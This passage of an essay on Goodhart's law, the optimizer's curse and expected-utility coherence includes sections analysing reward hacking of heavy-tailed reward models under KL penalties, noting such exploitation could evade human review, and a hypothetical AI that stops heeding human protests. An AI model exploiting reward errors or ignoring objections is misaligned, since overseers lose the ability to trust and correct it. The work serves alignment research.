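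The same problem affects software that improves AI systems automatically. In *SAGE* (2026), an AI agent proposes new prompts and promotes whichever shows the largest measured gain. The true gains averaged 1.02 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.88, while the measurements had an average standard error of 3.05. That makes α about 0.28, so a typical prompt that measured 6 per cent better was probably only about 2.4 per cent better.

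*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a general formula for systems of this kind. If the system measures each of n changes on fresh data and picks the one with the highest measured gain, that measured gain exceeds the change's true gain by (1 − α) × σ × κ on average. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten changes.

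Accepting only changes with a positive measured gain makes the overstatement worse when most changes are harmful. Suppose a change makes the system worse by e and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The change is accepted about 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53e on average. The system then records an average improvement of about half of e, although the change has made it worse by e.

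### Why the corrected estimates escape the curse

Luke Muehlhauser presented Smith and Winkler's remedy to readers interested in AI risk in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). One commenter objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, so the agent faces the same problem again.

If the prior is right, picking the option with the highest corrected estimate doesn't lead the agent to overestimate that option's value on average. An option's corrected estimate is its average true value over all the cases in which the agent would have seen the same raw estimates. Those raw estimates also determine which option the agent picks, so it picks the same option in all of these cases, and that option's true value averages out to its corrected estimate. This holds for any number of options.

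The original estimates were unbiased in another sense, because over many repetitions an option's estimates would average to its true value. But an agent choosing between options knows the estimates but not the true values, so it needs estimates that are right on average given what it has seen. Smith and Winkler describe this as a matter of proper conditioning.

### Can larger claims count for less?

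Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered the same correction as an answer to Pascal's mugging in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). Let the prior for the value of an action have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth e, on reasoning so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2e, so the error has a standard deviation of e. The corrected value is then

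e/(1 + e²).

A claim of 1 counts for 0.5, a claim of 10 for about 0.1 and a claim of 100 for about 0.01. A mugger who makes his number larger by adding arrows therefore makes his offer less attractive. This adjustment reduces large claims more than the leverage penalty does, under which the expected reward stays the same whatever he promises.

Karnofsky's result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 whatever the claim, the corrected value is e/101, and the mugger can make that as high as they like by claiming more. With a normal prior, the corrected value eventually falls only if the standard deviation grows faster than the square root of the claim. Karnofsky's assumption is reasonable for a stranger who names a number without evidence, but a careful analysis of a very large benefit might have a much smaller error.

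The shape of the prior matters just as much. Suppose a claim of 100 has an error with a standard deviation of 10. Karnofsky's normal prior corrects the value to about 1. A prior that is symmetric about zero and gives values larger in size than x a probability of 1/x² corrects it only to about 97. If the true value were near zero, the error would have to be about ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²³. But this prior gives values larger in size than 100 a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the agent sensibly concludes that the claim is roughly true.

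When the error is as large as the claim, a heavy-tailed prior still weakens Karnofsky's result. With the same power-law prior, a claim of 100 is corrected to about 0.1 instead of 0.01, though the corrected value still falls as claims grow. If the prior's tail shrinks only as 1/x, as in the St. Petersburg game, the corrected value levels off at about 1.5. If the tail is even heavier, the corrected value grows with the claim, so the mugger can again determine the decision by promising a large enough payoff.

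A heavy tail is a reasonable assumption, since some actions do far more good than others. Karnofsky allows for a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed and the value itself has a heavy right tail. If the logarithms of the errors vary as much as those of the true values, and both are centred on zero, a claim of a million shrinks to a typical value of about a thousand. This discount is severe, but larger claims still produce higher estimates.

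Heavy-tailed errors, by contrast, make shrinkage more important. They can also lead to catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy rises without limit while true value ends no higher than it began.

### What if the prior is wrong?

Karnofsky's illustration of shrinkage shows how much the result depends on the prior. The website BeerAdvocate ranked beers as if each had received ten extra reviews with the site's average score, 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. That order seems right, but the site gave no reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed that it had once used a larger number, and that the rankings changed dramatically when it lowered it. For a charity, it is also unclear which average should be the prior mean.

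Yudkowsky objects that searching over many options will also find mistakes in the prior and in the agent's beliefs about its own errors. Suppose the agent in his example knows how noisy its estimates are for four of the five bad actions, but thinks the errors for the fifth have a standard deviation of 10 when it is really 100. It now multiplies the distance between that action's estimate and the prior mean by 0.69 instead of 0.022. The action wins if its estimate is at least about 20, which happens about 35 per cent of the time.

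A wider search makes this much worse. If the agent has the same prior but faces a thousand bad actions, and misjudges the noise in one out of every hundred, it picks one of the ten misjudged actions about 99 per cent of the time, even though it judged the noise correctly for the other 990.

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, reaches a similar conclusion in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. His main reason is that Bayesian estimates may not be calibrated. An agent's estimates are calibrated if nobody could improve them by systematically moving all the estimates of a given size up or down. Bayes' rule guarantees this if the prior is correct, and often when at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true.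 Without such an assumption, an agent can keep updating on evidence and still predictably overestimate.

Demski thinks that learning to be calibrated helps a lot against the regressional variant, because an agent that has repeatedly found its high estimates to be too high will lower them. It doesn't help much with extreme values that the agent has rarely or never met, and those are the values a strong search ends up selecting.

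*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example of this gap. A straight-line model of how well a treatment works is accurate and calibrated on data from random assignment. The line is highest at the strongest treatment, where the data are sparse, so an optimiser picks that treatment. The model predicts a large benefit there, but the real benefit is zero. The predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large because the model's measured accuracy and calibration come from treatments that the optimiser doesn't choose.

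### Uncertainty about the goal

An AI system can also be uncertain about what it should value. Its designers could give it several candidate utility functions, with a probability for each, and have it maximise the average. They would hope that an action which scores well only because of a mistake in one candidate will score badly under the others.

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) examines when this works. In its example, a robot gives a probability of 50.1 per cent to a function that rewards each turn it spends on the left square and 49.9 per cent to one that rewards each turn on the right. The best policy is to go left and stay there forever. The small difference in probability makes the right-hand function irrelevant, yet a supporter of either function would have accepted the policy before knowing which would get the higher probability, because a robot that walked back and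 forth would waste turns in between.

The average gives much worse results when the functions have different ranges. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to function F, which runs from 0 to 10, and 0.1 per cent to function G, which runs from 0 to a million. One plan scores 10 on F and 0 on G, for a weighted average of 9.99. Another scores 0 on F and a million on G, for a weighted average of 1,000. The system chooses the second plan although it is 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is worthless.

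This is Pascal's mugging again, except that the vast payoff comes from the choice of units. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so the designers could multiply G by 1,000 without changing the preferences it represents, and it would count a thousand times as much in the average. Armstrong proposes normalising the functions. If both run from 0 to 1, the plans above score 0.999 and 0.001, and the system chooses the sensible one. He admits that every standard way of normalising introduces its own distortions. For instance, if G had a wide range because it took account of far more people, rescaling would discard that information.

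Normalising is one of Armstrong's four conditions for not worrying unduly about Goodhart effects. The system should also average over the candidates instead of following the most probable one, and account for diminishing returns where the designers' values have them. If each extra turn on the same square is worth slightly less, the robot keeps visiting both squares.

The remaining condition is that the ideal utility function is among the candidates and doesn't start with an unfairly low probability. Armstrong thinks this condition is the hardest to meet, and he is probably right. If human values take 100 more bits to describe than a crude proxy, a prior based on program length makes them 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable than the proxy.

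Demski doubts that averaging helps enough. If every candidate function is slightly wrong, their average will be slightly wrong too. Even a true candidate can be outweighed by the others. Suppose the true function has a probability of 40 per cent and all the functions range from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others averages 0.6, so it beats a plan that scores 1 on the true function and 0 on the others, which averages 0.4. In the worst case, a function needs a probability above one half to be guaranteed any influence.

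Demski concedes that real candidates would probably agree about more than this, because all had to fit the same evidence about what people want. Armstrong replied that the worst case also requires the true utility to be roughly proportional to resources. If it instead falls steeply when some essential good runs out, the system can protect most of that utility with little loss to the other candidates, and doing so will raise the average.

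Another answer is to let the system learn which function is right. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Armstrong's robot can't do this. When a system can, settling on the current average and optimising that is almost always worse than learning.

Yudkowsky describes a problem that can arise as a system learns. Suppose the designers define human values by some formal procedure applied to human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats people's protests as evidence about those values and avoids drastic actions. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that feeding people heroin is the best outcome under the definition it was given. Because it is no longer uncertain about what the definition implies, it no longer treats protests as evidence.

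The system's uncertainty protected people only while it happened to cover the designers' mistake. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve wouldn't help either, because the system would then never treat protests as evidence. A system cautious enough to allow for every possible mistake might never act.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that these are all objections to bad priors, and that an agent can't avoid having a prior. As σμ grows in the shrinkage formula, α approaches 1 and the estimates are barely shrunk. An agent that takes its estimates at face value therefore acts as if enormous values were no less likely than ordinary ones, which is a worse assumption than almost any prior someone would choose deliberately. In Yudkowsky's example, taking estimates at face value led to the wrong choice 90 per cent of the time.

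The prior can also come from data. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) studies a method that needs only the estimates themselves and the size of their noise. For an estimate z with normal errors of standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

z + σ² × (slope of ln f at z),

where f is the density of all the estimates. If higher estimates are much rarer than lower ones near z, the slope is negative and the formula lowers z. This works well when there are thousands of comparable estimates. At the far end of the range, however, few estimates are available from which to measure the slope, so the correction is least reliable for the options that a maximiser is most likely to choose.

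A prior also doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study online experiments at Meta, where the same data often serve both to choose a change and to measure its effect. They warn that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the prior, arguably even more so after selection. In simulations in the 2026 version of the paper, ordinary shrinkage performs best when the prior is correct, but gets worse as the true effects move away from the assumed mean, because it shrinks the estimates too much. Their method adds a separate adjustment for each experiment and does better than raw estimates at every prior mean they tried.

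Those simulations concern modest errors in the prior and effects of ordinary size. A Bayesian could extend the approach by giving the agent a prior over its own possible mistakes, including misjudging the noise in an estimate. In the example with the thousand bad actions, the agent would allow for a one in a hundred chance that an estimate which looks reliable has errors ten times as large as they seem. It would then treat an estimate far outside the usual range as a sign of such a mistake and discount it heavily. This works only if the agent foresees the kind of mistake, though it doesn't need to foresee where the mistake will occur.

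Demski grants that if a probability distribution captured all of an agent's uncertainty, the agent could do no better than maximise expected value. He doubts that any distribution a system could use would capture all of its uncertainty, because the system is a small part of a world much more complicated than its model. He suspects that greater certainty about the utility function justifies harder optimisation, but never unlimited optimisation, which is a reason to look at systems that optimise less hard.

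## When does optimising a proxy bring no gain in true value?

Developers who add a KL penalty to a chatbot's training maximise

E[U] − β × D,

where E[U] is the average proxy score, D is the divergence from the base policy, and β sets how heavily it counts. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Some policies then reach any average score, however high, with almost no divergence and no gain in true value.

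They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post that led to the paper, its authors explain that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely forgets an old task when it learns a new one. Similarly, optimisation leaves true value where it started rather than driving it towards minus infinity.

### Any average score at almost no divergence

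Suppose that scores under the base policy follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1. The average score is 1.5, and a score above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy raises that probability to 10⁻⁵ and otherwise behaves as before. Scores above a million average 1.5 million, so they add 15 to the average, which rises to about 16.5. The divergence is

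10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × ln(1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0003 nats.

If the new policy instead gives scores above a billion with probability 10⁻⁵, it adds 15,000 to the average score, and the divergence is still only 0.0005 nats.

Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to every heavy-tailed distribution. The proof raises the chance of exceeding some threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average when t is large. If F(t) is the original chance of exceeding t, the divergence is at most about

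(c/t) × ln(1/F(t)).

With the power law above, ln(1/F(t)) is 3 × ln t, which grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. With an exponential tail, F(t) is e⁻ᵗ, so ln(1/F(t)) equals t and the divergence stays near c. In this case, raising the probability of scores above a million to 10⁻⁵ adds 10 to the average and produces a divergence of about 10 nats.

Theorem 2 covers light tails. A small divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. If true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise its average by at most 0.024, so nearly all of the extra 15 points in the example must be error.

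Theorem 3 applies the result to language models. The new policy multiplies the probability of every reply scoring above t by one factor and that of every other reply by another. The divergence between the two distributions of replies then equals the divergence between the two distributions of scores. A language model can produce the new distribution exactly, because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

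The policy in the example is a gamble on a rare, vast payoff. It copies the base policy 99,999 times in 100,000 and gets about 91 per cent of its expected score from the one remaining case. A system that maximises expected proxy score accepts this gamble because the size of the payoff outweighs its improbability, which is also why Bostrom's Pascal hands his wallet to the mugger. What the system gives up is the divergence penalty, which can shrink as the payoff grows. Unlike the mugger's payoff, which would be real if he were telling the truth, this payoff is an error in the score.

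Someone who read a thousand of this policy's replies would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual. The policy would be easier to catch during training, because ordinary training reinforces only replies the system has tried, and a score of a million would stand out in the logs. That safeguard would be weaker if a system could work out where the reward model makes mistakes without trying the replies.

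These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. When errors are heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no maximum, and many different policies exceed any given score. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that reward and divergence will both grow during training, in which case true value might grow too.

### What happens when only high scores survive?

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation, in which the system draws outcomes from the base distribution and keeps only those whose proxy score is at least t. A larger t means harder optimisation. If the error X is independent of the true value V, the tail of X largely determines how the true value of the kept outcomes changes as t rises.

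The table gives the average true value of the surviving outcomes when V is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Proxy score above | Power-law error, 1/x³ | Exponential error, e⁻ˣ | Normal error, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 50 |

An outcome with a true value of 1 needs an error above 99 to pass a threshold of 100, while one with a true value of 0 needs an error above 100. Under the power law, an error above 99 is only 3 per cent more likely than one above 100, so the threshold hardly favours the better outcome. Under the normal distribution, an error above 99 is about 10⁴³ times more likely. With exponential errors, the ratio is 2.7 at every threshold, so raising the threshold makes no further difference.

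Theorem 5 describes the power-law column. It assumes that V has a finite average and that X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent subexponential errors exceeds a large value about twice as often as a single error does, because usually one of the two is large enough by itself. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, the average of V among the survivors returns to its original level as t grows.

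The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges:

- Extremely low values are too rare to affect the average.
- For moderate values, the chance of a large enough error is nearly the same whatever V is, so V keeps its original distribution.
- Outcomes in which V and X are both fairly large are much less likely than outcomes in which X is large alone.
- Values of V that pass the threshold almost unaided are too rare, because V has the lighter tail.

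Theorem 6 covers errors such as those in the normal column, where the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes vanishingly small compared with the chance of exceeding t as t grows. If V has no upper bound, its average among the survivors then grows without limit as the threshold rises. For any level c, outcomes with V below c need at least one more unit of error to pass the threshold than outcomes with V above c + 1, so raising the threshold makes survivors of the first kind ever rarer relative to the second.

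El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach similar results using a different method. They measure the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring options. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation falls to about zero, making further optimisation useless, and strong if it becomes negative, making further optimisation harmful.

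In their simplest case, the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. As the proxy increases, the average goal rises and then levels off, at 0.9 if the errors average 0.1 and at 0.58 if they average 1. With power-law errors, the average goal rises, falls sharply and ends at its original 0.5. They call this outcome a strong Goodhart's law, and Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic.

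They also estimate how much selection it could take for the harm to start in the power-law case. If ρ is the original correlation between proxy and goal, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options may be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, this limit is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The estimate is a rough guide for a bounded goal. In one of their examples with a heavy-tailed goal, the harm starts only at about the top one in four million.

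Their computations suggest that, with log-normal errors, the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They doubt that the computations are reliable. Even if the computations are right, Theorem 5 implies that the second rise can't last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and the goal is bounded.

### When true value has the heavier tail

If the true value V has a much heavier tail than the error X, their roles in Theorem 5 are reversed. As the threshold rises, the average error among the survivors returns to its level before selection, and nearly all the gain in score comes from true value. Suppose the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for true value and 1/x⁵ for the error. A score above 100 is then about 10,000 times more likely to come from an extremely good outcome than from an extreme error, and the survivors have an average true value of about 150. El-Mhamdi and Hoang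 find that the correlation between proxy and goal approaches 1 in such cases, so the proxy becomes more trustworthy as selection gets harder.

This is the best argument for strong optimisation. A few research ideas or companies may be worth thousands of times more than a typical one, and a cautious selector who ignored the highest estimates would miss most of the available value. But the argument holds only if the errors are less extreme than the values. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers an AI that generates proposals for alignment research, with human ratings as the proxy. Nobody knows whether the value of such proposals is heavy-tailed, so the post recommends finding an evaluator whose errors are light-tailed.

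An error with a slightly heavier tail than true value V does not cause catastrophic Goodhart. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for the error and 1/x³·⁵ for V, only about one in a hundred scores above 10,000 is due to an extreme true value. But those outcomes are worth about 14,000 on average, so they raise the average true value of all outcomes scoring above 10,000 to about 140. This average grows in proportion to the square root of the threshold t. Theorem 5 therefore requires the tails to differ by more than a factor of t.

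El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative whenever the error has the heavier power-law tail. This doesn't follow from their formula when the exponents differ by less than 1. With the exponents just used, the constant they call positive is actually negative, so the correlation is positive. The corrected result agrees with Theorem 5 that harm requires the exponents to differ by more than 1.

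### Does a light tail make the penalty safe?

If X and V are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper bound, then the average V under the policy that maximises the penalised objective E[U] − β × D grows without limit as β falls towards zero (Theorem 4).

The best policy multiplies the base probability of each outcome by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves this for a finite set of policies by showing that any other choice loses an amount equal to its divergence from the best one. Since U = X + V, the multiplier is e^(X/β) × e^(V/β). If X and V are independent, the policy changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if there were no error. When V is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the policy raises its mean to 1/β, which is 10 when β is 0.1.

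The theorem seems to need lighter tails than Kwa and colleagues state. Let V be normal as before and let the error be exponential, with a chance e⁻ˣ of exceeding x. By their definition this tail is light. Rescaling the probabilities requires the average of e^(X/β), which is

∫ e^(x/β) × e⁻ˣ dx, for x from 0 to infinity.

This is finite only if β is greater than 1. As β falls towards 1, the average V rises towards 1. Once β reaches 1, the integral is infinite and no best policy exists. If policies are restricted to errors below n, the best one at β = 1 scores ln n + ½, which grows without limit as n does. The average V under a best policy therefore never exceeds 1, and the limit in the theorem refers to policies that don't exist.

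The proof assumes that the rescaled policy exists for every β. The theorem can be repaired by requiring the tails of X and V to be lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are. Theorem 6 already excludes exponential errors.

In a real system, the reward has a maximum, so a best policy always exists. Suppose the errors follow the 1/x³ power law but can't exceed a million. With β at 1 and independent errors, the best policy still raises the average V to 1, even though almost every reply has an error of nearly a million. A policy that left V unchanged would score only half a point less than the best policy's score of nearly a million. Training could therefore get within one point of the best possible score without raising true value at all.

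Some developers adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the problem worse. If the target is 1 nat in the same example, almost all of the best policy's divergence comes from making errors near a million more frequent. Keeping to the target requires a β of about 25,000, so V averages only 0.00004. Optimising V directly with the same divergence would have raised its average to 1.4.

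Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an informal model in which the AI can change the quality of its replies, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme the resulting errors are. They argue that when the expected reward is already large, the AI gains more by giving up quality and using the divergence this frees for larger errors. In another case they describe, developers pass the average reward through a function with a ceiling. A policy near the ceiling can improve its total only by reducing the divergence, and true value returns to its base level.

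Later work still needs assumptions about tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with a KL penalty and an inaccurate model, but assumes light-tailed noise and lists heavy tails as an open problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence instead of KL can keep the proxy score bounded for some heavy-tailed rewards.

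### When errors depend on true value

Theorems 4, 5 and 6 all assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues concede does not seem to hold in practice. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses one reason, the claim that human raters make regular and predictable mistakes. If raters tend to overrate confident falsehoods, for example, the error is largest where true value is low.

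If errors are independent of true value V, selecting for a high proxy score can't lower the average V, because a better outcome always needs a smaller error to pass the threshold. If errors depend on V, selection can lower the average, even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of V. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = −1. The errors are normal and average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for good replies and 3 for bad ones. A good reply scores above 6 only if its error exceeds 5, which happens once in 3.5 million cases. A bad reply needs an error above 7, which happens about once in a hundred. Nearly all replies that score above 6 are therefore bad, and their average V is almost −1, compared with 0 for all replies.

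Thomas, one of the paper's authors, once suggested that one might replace independence with some requirement that the errors have light tails at every value of V. The chatbot example shows that such a requirement would also have to limit how much the spread of the errors changes with V.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difficulty in a footnote, where V is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and otherwise there is no error. They report that the average V among outcomes scoring above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but the limit seems to be 1. At a threshold of 40, nearly all the outcomes that pass have a V between −1 and 1 and a huge error. An outcome with V = 1 needs an error above 39 to pass, while one with V = 0 needs an error above 40, which is about 20,000 times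 less likely. The outcomes that pass therefore tend to have a V close to 1, with an average of about 0.89. The footnote's main point still holds, because the average V stays bounded even though the errors are unbiased and light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which optimising the proxy makes the true value fall without limit. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their tail gets heavier as the true value falls. The highest proxy scores therefore come increasingly from the worst outcomes.

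Dependence isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a goal and an error that are jointly normal and may be correlated. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average goal among proxy scores above a large m is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive, so the goal keeps growing. They call this a benign Goodhart's law, because the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the top scores but optimisation still increases the goal. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts the goal from the proxy. In a normal model, extreme optimisation therefore fails only if the proxy was uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the goal at the start.

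In their other example, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. If the error's tail is 1/x³, the goal averages 1 before selection but about one millionth among cases with proxy scores above 100. With a lighter tail of 1/x⁴, the average after selection would be about one hundred-millionth. A lighter error tail therefore makes the outcome worse if this kind of dependence remains.

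A training penalty doesn't remove the effect of dependence. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a mixture of a reply's true acceptability and a spurious component. In its two-point example, training lowers the share of acceptable replies, although the reward had seemed to predict acceptability well. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence also explains why true value falls in some experiments with reward models whose scores appear light-tailed.

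### Failure without extreme errors

Proxy optimisation can also do harm when every error is small and nothing is uncertain. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all of them, while the proxy leaves some out. Increasing any feature uses up more of a limited budget. If optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature must be at its minimum, since otherwise the optimiser could reduce that feature and use the freed budget to increase one that the proxy includes.

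In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. If the proxy counts only happiness, optimising it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a true utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a true utility of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, for a true utility of 4.

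In the notation U = V + X, the error here is −y. It rises as beauty falls, so it depends on part of the true value. It stays between −4.25 and 0, so no tail is involved.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness, under which the feasible states above any level of true utility form a closed and bounded set. Neth argues that this condition doesn't identify the right cases. Compactness guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, as the second starting point shows. It also excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can fail for those functions too.

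Neth's main alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state in which this feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than doing nothing. For instance, a department that rewards only the number of papers published may end up with many papers that are together worth less than the few it published before.

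The proof is sound, but Actual Balance assumes much of what is in dispute, because it directly implies that the outcome is worse once optimisation drives the neglected features to their minimum. The condition is plausible for narrow proxies such as publication counts, but less obviously true of a reward model trained on broad human judgements, which may leave out only minor features. The result also covers only where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there.

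### Is harm the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a strong Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down everything they want, so the proxy leaves many aspects of their goal unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. The paper holds that avoiding harm requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, and concludes that this is unlikely.

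That requirement is too strict. In the table above, a normal goal and a normal error have equally thin tails, and true value still grows without limit. When the error is exponential, it has the heavier tail, and true value levels off without falling. Maier and colleagues also use "benign" for cases where the goal has the heavier tail, while Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their benign result for two light tails. A proxy can leave many aspects of a goal unmeasured without producing a heavy tail, though these omissions make dependence between error and value likely.

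Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict where optimisation will start to do harm, because that depends on how true value is distributed, and nobody can express true value mathematically. This claim is better supported. In the power-law column, the average true value falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as the threshold rises from 5 to 10, while the proxy scores only go up. Developers would notice the fall only if they judged the true value of some of the selected outcomes.

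Testing the proxy before optimisation may not reveal the problem either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations change a user's preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best version gave 56,539.

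## Would an advanced AI system maximise expected utility at all?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that any sufficiently capable AI system will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, even if nobody sets out to build one. If so, extreme payoffs could mislead these systems too. He claimed that an agent will sometimes give up resources for nothing if no utility function fits its choices. Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Developers work to make their systems competent, customers abandon systems that waste money, and an AI that notices this flaw in itself has a reason to correct it. These pressures should leave systems that act as if they maximised expected utility, whether or not they calculate it.

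### A money pump, step by step

Philosophers call a series of trades that drains an agent in this way a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs only $500 each time, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 matters more than rank. The dean has already offered A. The academic pays the dean $20 to replace A with C, $20 to replace C with B, and $20 to replace B with A, and so ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

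Someone who knew the dean's plan could avoid this by reasoning backwards. They would accept the third trade if they got that far, so accepting the second would leave them with A and $60 poorer. They would rather refuse the second trade and keep C, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to A.

Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that works even on an agent with foresight. In terms of the contracts, the dean announces three offers in advance, and the first one the academic accepts ends the meeting:

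1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

The academic could keep A for free by refusing all three offers. But they know they would accept the third offer, since they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20. They prefer A less $20, so they pay the $20. With a longer list of offers, Gustafsson raises the loss above $1,000,000.

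This pump exploits cyclic preferences, but expected utility theory also requires independence, the condition that mixing two gambles with a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Independence makes an outcome count in strict proportion to its probability. Yudkowsky illustrates a pump for violations of it with a version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair is equivalent to being offered the first pair only after winning a coin toss. Someone with these preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble and, if they win the toss, another penny to switch back.

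They could keep both pennies by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it. Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that giving up independence doesn't make an agent exploitable, but this is still disputed. Gustafsson thinks that sticking to plans has problems of its own, and *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) presents a new money pump against agents who treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

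### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writers on AI risk often say that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. Thornley (2023) examined the theorems they cite in *There are no coherence theorems* and found that none proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms and don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem comes closest. It connects maximising expected utility with following an undominated policy, which means that no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all others. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

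Thornley challenges the assumption of completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap, so its preferences are incomplete and no utility function can represent them.

A trader might try to exploit the gap by swapping the egg for the album and then the album for a slightly damaged egg. Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up the perfect egg, it keeps the album. If the agent has transitive strict preferences and foresight, this rule never makes it act against its preferences, and it blocks every money pump of this kind. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they don't show that an agent with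 preference gaps must obey those axioms.

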